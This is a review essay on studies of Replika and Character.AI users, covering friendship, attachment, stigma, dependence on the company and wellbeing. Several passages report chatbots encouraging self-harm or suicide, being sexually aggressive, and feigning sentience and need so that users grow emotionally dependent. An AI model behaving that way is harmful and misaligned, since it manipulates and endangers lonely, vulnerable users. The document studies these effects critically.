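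The researchers group two problems under similarity that seem quite different: Replika's poor memory, which better software can improve, and its lack of a life of its own to talk about. One woman could laugh with friends of ten to twenty years about things they had done together, but Replika could add nothing to those memories. Brandtzaeg and colleagues conclude that similarity may matter less in friendships with chatbots. But it may matter just as much, and users may be settling for a lesser friendship. The woman who called her friendship with Replika "pretty equal" also called it "friendship lite", a good addition to human friends and better than having none.

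Replika was clearly more available than human friends, who were often busy. A woman in her fifties could talk to it when she woke at night and couldn't get back to sleep. A few participants thought the friendship was as good as one with a person. One man found it deeper because Replika had nobody else.

Brandtzaeg and colleagues call this a personalised friendship, one that revolves around the user's needs and interests and can be shaped by the user. They see it as continuing a trend that the sociologist Barry Wellman called networked individualism, in which people move from close-knit groups to looser networks centred on themselves. Social media lets people choose their friends more freely, and a chatbot also lets them choose what the friend is like. The researchers acknowledge that such one-sided dependence would usually be unhealthy between people, but they consider it natural with a chatbot.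 That may be true of the chatbot's side, but it leaves open how the imbalance affects the user.

### Whether the friendship is an illusion

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, argued in 2011 that any friendship a robot provides is illusory. Brandtzaeg and colleagues disagree and regard friendship with AI as a new kind of friendship.

The interviews are good evidence against the idea that users are simply fooled. Some participants stressed that Replika was artificial and had no real emotions, and a few compared it to a game or an imaginary friend. But Turkle's objection can also mean that friendship requires someone on the other side who cares. The researchers started from a dictionary definition that describes friends as concerned with each other's needs, and they say Replika only mimics this concern. Interviews with users can't show that the concern is real.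 These users have a friend if feeling befriended is enough, but if friendship requires real concern, they have something else that they value.

In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what users believe. They surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom used their chatbot for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 15 from each group. On average, Replika users rated their love for the chatbot at 6.6 out of 10, while ChatGPT users rated theirs at 2.4. Yet Replika users rated their chatbot's personhood at only 3.5 out of 7, compared with 2.3 for ChatGPT.

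The researchers use the term "bounded personhood" to describe how people become deeply attached to a chatbot but stop short of treating it as fully a person. One man considered himself married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with it, but was "not ready" to believe it had thoughts and emotions. Users said the relationship felt real during a conversation but impossible when they thought about it afterwards.

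However, the term describes only some of these users. About half of the Replika interviewees credited it with genuinely humanlike qualities, and 27% of Replika users in the survey believed that some AI was sentient, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users. If they are wrong about Replika, Turkle's worry applies more directly to them than to the users who had doubts.

Some interviewees also felt a duty to their Replika while holding power over it, as Brandtzaeg and colleagues had found. One woman regularly backed up her Replika's chats because she felt she owed it that as a partner. Another asked hers whether it should recommend that she delete the app, and it replied that it wanted a week or two of holiday. She was heartbroken and begged for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from its memory.

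### Wellbeing, social life and stigma

Skjuve and colleagues reported that the 18 users in their 2021 study found their relationships with Replika rewarding and believed that it had improved their wellbeing. According to SINTEF, many users felt less lonely or understood themselves better, and one said, "Without Replika, I would never have made it through". Replika repeatedly encouraged another user to take up her old hobbies, which she said enriched her life.

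The effects on users' social lives were mixed. One person said feeling comfortable with Replika had made them comfortable talking to other people. Skjuve thought Replika may have led some users to isolate themselves more, though those users did not see this as a bad thing. Measuring wellbeing by asking the user has a weakness here, since someone who is content to see less of their friends will report a good outcome even if the friends would disagree.

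Manoli and colleagues conclude that people mostly use chatbots to supplement human relationships. But one of their interviewees, a divorced man of 43, stopped looking for human dates as soon as he met his Replika, because it could give him all he needed "without the hassle" of a human partner.

Users in the 2021 study also felt that other people looked down on these relationships. According to Manoli and colleagues, earlier research found that Replika users often hesitated to tell anyone and met with negative reactions when others found out. The high shame score in their own survey is poor evidence of this stigma, because the labels for shame and respect may have been swapped. Replika users scored 7.2 out of 10 for shame and only 1.4 for respect for the chatbot, despite reporting high love and gratitude. ChatGPT users also scored higher on shame (5.6) than on respect (0.9).

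### Dependence on the company

Skjuve told SINTEF that users' dependence on the company behind Replika was one of the most worrying aspects of these relationships. The company could change the chatbot, charge for it or withdraw it. Replika was free at the time, but a paywall was due in six months, and Skjuve expected some people to feel lured into a relationship that they would then have to pay to continue. The user who had become more comfortable with other people thanks to Replika also said "I could never bring myself to delete it".

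The warning soon proved accurate. In late 2020, Reddit users reported that the company had moved many free features into a paid subscription. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) reports that some who could not afford it described losing a friend or partner, and a few mentioned self-harm or suicide. Software updates also caused distress. One user thought even their Replika hated them, until they read on the forum that the company had updated it.

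In early 2023 Replika's developer temporarily removed erotic role-play after complaints that the chatbot was sexually aggressive. In a study published in 2025, Ray Djufril, Jessica Frampton and Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick asked 29 users in romantic relationships with Replika about the change. Almost all said it had damaged their wellbeing and their connection with the chatbot, according to The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies*. A 62-year-old man compared it to a partner saying "let's just be friends" while behaving like a different person. Another man said he had mental breakdowns every night for seven to ten days.

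Many participants blamed the developers and saw their Replika as a fellow victim. Some became more committed, including one man who role-played a wedding and honeymoon during the ban. Djufril and colleagues explain this commitment with the investment model, a theory that people find it harder to leave a relationship the more time and emotion they have put into it. The model adds past investment to the rewards and costs in Altman and Taylor's theory. A user may stay after the rewards have fallen if leaving would waste what they have put in.

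These 29 people had all chosen the romantic setting and came from Replika communities on Facebook and Reddit, so casual users probably minded the change much less. The sample would also miss anyone who had left both the app and the forums in disgust. PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI* notes that the anonymous survey may have helped people be open about a stigmatised relationship.

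The episode also shows the limits of the power that users felt over Replika. They could change its personality or erase a conversation, but the company could change the chatbot for everyone at once.

### Harm through emotional dependence

Laestadius and colleagues challenge the mostly favourable picture of Replika in early research. They searched Reddit's Replika forum for posts containing words connected with mental health, such as "lonely", "therapist" and "suicidal". After removing irrelevant posts, they had 582 from 500 usernames, written between June 2017 and April 2021. Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, and some contained both.

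They explain the harm as emotional dependence, a term from research on unhealthy human relationships for an excessive attachment that someone keeps up even though it hurts them. On their account, it develops when three things come together:

- The user needs emotional or social support.
- Replika provides support that helps at least partly.
- Replika gives the impression that it is sentient and needs the user too.

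Unlike people hooked on social media, users took on Replika's supposed point of view and tried to meet its needs. One felt guilty about neglecting Replika and imagined it waiting by the phone. Another believed they had "raised" a depressed Replika through their own negativity, but could not delete it because it was their best friend.

Once users depended on Replika, the company's changes to the app and the chatbot's replies could both hurt them. Replika sometimes changed the subject while someone was explaining their worries, and in the worst cases it encouraged self-harm or suicide. A casual user might laugh at a bad reply or delete the app, but someone in a crisis with nobody else to turn to could end up feeling much worse.

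This account overlaps heavily with the friendship interviews. Brandtzaeg and colleagues count a user's concern for a lonely Replika as part of the "us" side of friendship, while Laestadius and colleagues see a similar concern as one reason people stay in a harmful relationship. Both can be right, since a little responsibility for Replika might make someone feel needed but could also trap a person who is already struggling.

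Laestadius and colleagues cite the 2021 study, along with an earlier one, as evidence of largely positive outcomes. This fairly summarizes the 2021 findings on wellbeing but leaves out the stigma and the mixed social effects. Elsewhere they acknowledge that attached users in the 2021 study feared the grief of losing Replika. They also note that the interviews took place in spring 2019, before Replika became more immersive and introduced a paid version, so part of the disagreement may come from differences between versions of the app.

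The 2021 study interviewed established users, so it would have missed anyone who had been hurt and left, and probably people too distressed or ashamed to volunteer. The friendship study did include some people who had ended their friendship with Replika.

The Reddit search, by contrast, misses many contented users, because someone who posts a joke or a picture of their Replika will rarely use the word "depressed". It also misses everyone who never posts. Most posts captured only one moment, so we can't tell from them whether the writer felt better a week later. We therefore can't infer much from the ratio of 218 to 144 about how common harm is among Replika users. The posts do show that serious harm occurs, which could easily have gone undetected in 18 interviews with satisfied users.

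The forum users generally said they had been lonely before they found Replika. The researchers argue that for someone with no other company, the risk of dependence has to be weighed against the support the person would otherwise lack.

### A year with Character.AI

To find out whether companion chatbots make people worse off, researchers need to follow a larger group for longer. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI in the United States, and 439 of them again about twelve months later. By then, 108 of these had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers counted their use as zero.

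They measured three kinds of engagement: how much chatbots were part of a person's daily life (intensity), how much the person used them for companionship, and how easy the person found it to tell them personal things. They measured wellbeing with six statements about matters such as life satisfaction, loneliness and support. In the second survey, participants also estimated how much time they spent with other people in person.

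People who were more engaged at the start tended to be more engaged a year later, and those who were more engaged at that point had slightly lower wellbeing, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier wellbeing. The table gives standardised coefficients, so a value of −0.07 means that people one standard deviation higher in disclosure were 0.07 standard deviations lower in wellbeing, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

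| Engagement at the second survey | Link to wellbeing | Link to time with people | Link to wellbeing through time with people | Remaining link to wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use (from users' own descriptions) | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The effects are small, and the statistical evidence for some of them is weak. The link between disclosure and wellbeing narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.056), although the indirect path from earlier disclosure through later disclosure just reached it (−0.02, p = 0.048). Companionship use had no significant link to wellbeing when the researchers measured it with a rating scale. None of the three kinds of engagement at the first survey directly predicted wellbeing a year later.

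Lower in-person contact probably explains part of the link between chatbots and wellbeing, but most of the link is still unexplained. Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower contact is the main explanation, yet for disclosure it accounts for only about 0.02 of the total of 0.07, or less than a third. The remaining link was no longer statistically significant, but that does not make it zero. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the remaining link was larger and significant for both intensity (−0.11) and disclosure (−0.11).

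The study also offers evidence on whether disclosure and closeness reinforce each other. When the researchers considered all three kinds of engagement together, people who found it easier to disclose at the start still did so a year later (0.14), but they did not go on to use chatbots significantly more intensively (−0.03) or more for companionship (0.08). Intensity at the start did predict later disclosure (0.28), which suggests that heavy use leads to disclosure more than the reverse. Among people who kept using chatbots, earlier disclosure predicted more companionship use (0.17), so disclosure and closeness may still reinforce each other for those who stay.

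Zhang and colleagues cannot establish that chatbots caused the lower wellbeing. They measured in-person contact only in the second survey, along with later chatbot engagement and wellbeing, so any of the three could have influenced the others. Someone who loses touch with friends may become unhappy and turn to a chatbot, much as the lonely Reddit users described. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. People with higher wellbeing or heavier chatbot use at the start were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but could not adjust for any they had not measured.

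A randomised trial deals with this problem better. In *A longitudinal randomized control study of companion chatbot use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. That makes rapid harm to the average user less likely, but three weeks of short, assigned conversations cannot rule out a slow decline in contact over a year, or harm to people who seek out a companion because they are lonely. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their social lives more, but the trial did not randomise this perception, so a desire for company may have influenced both the perception and the reported effect.
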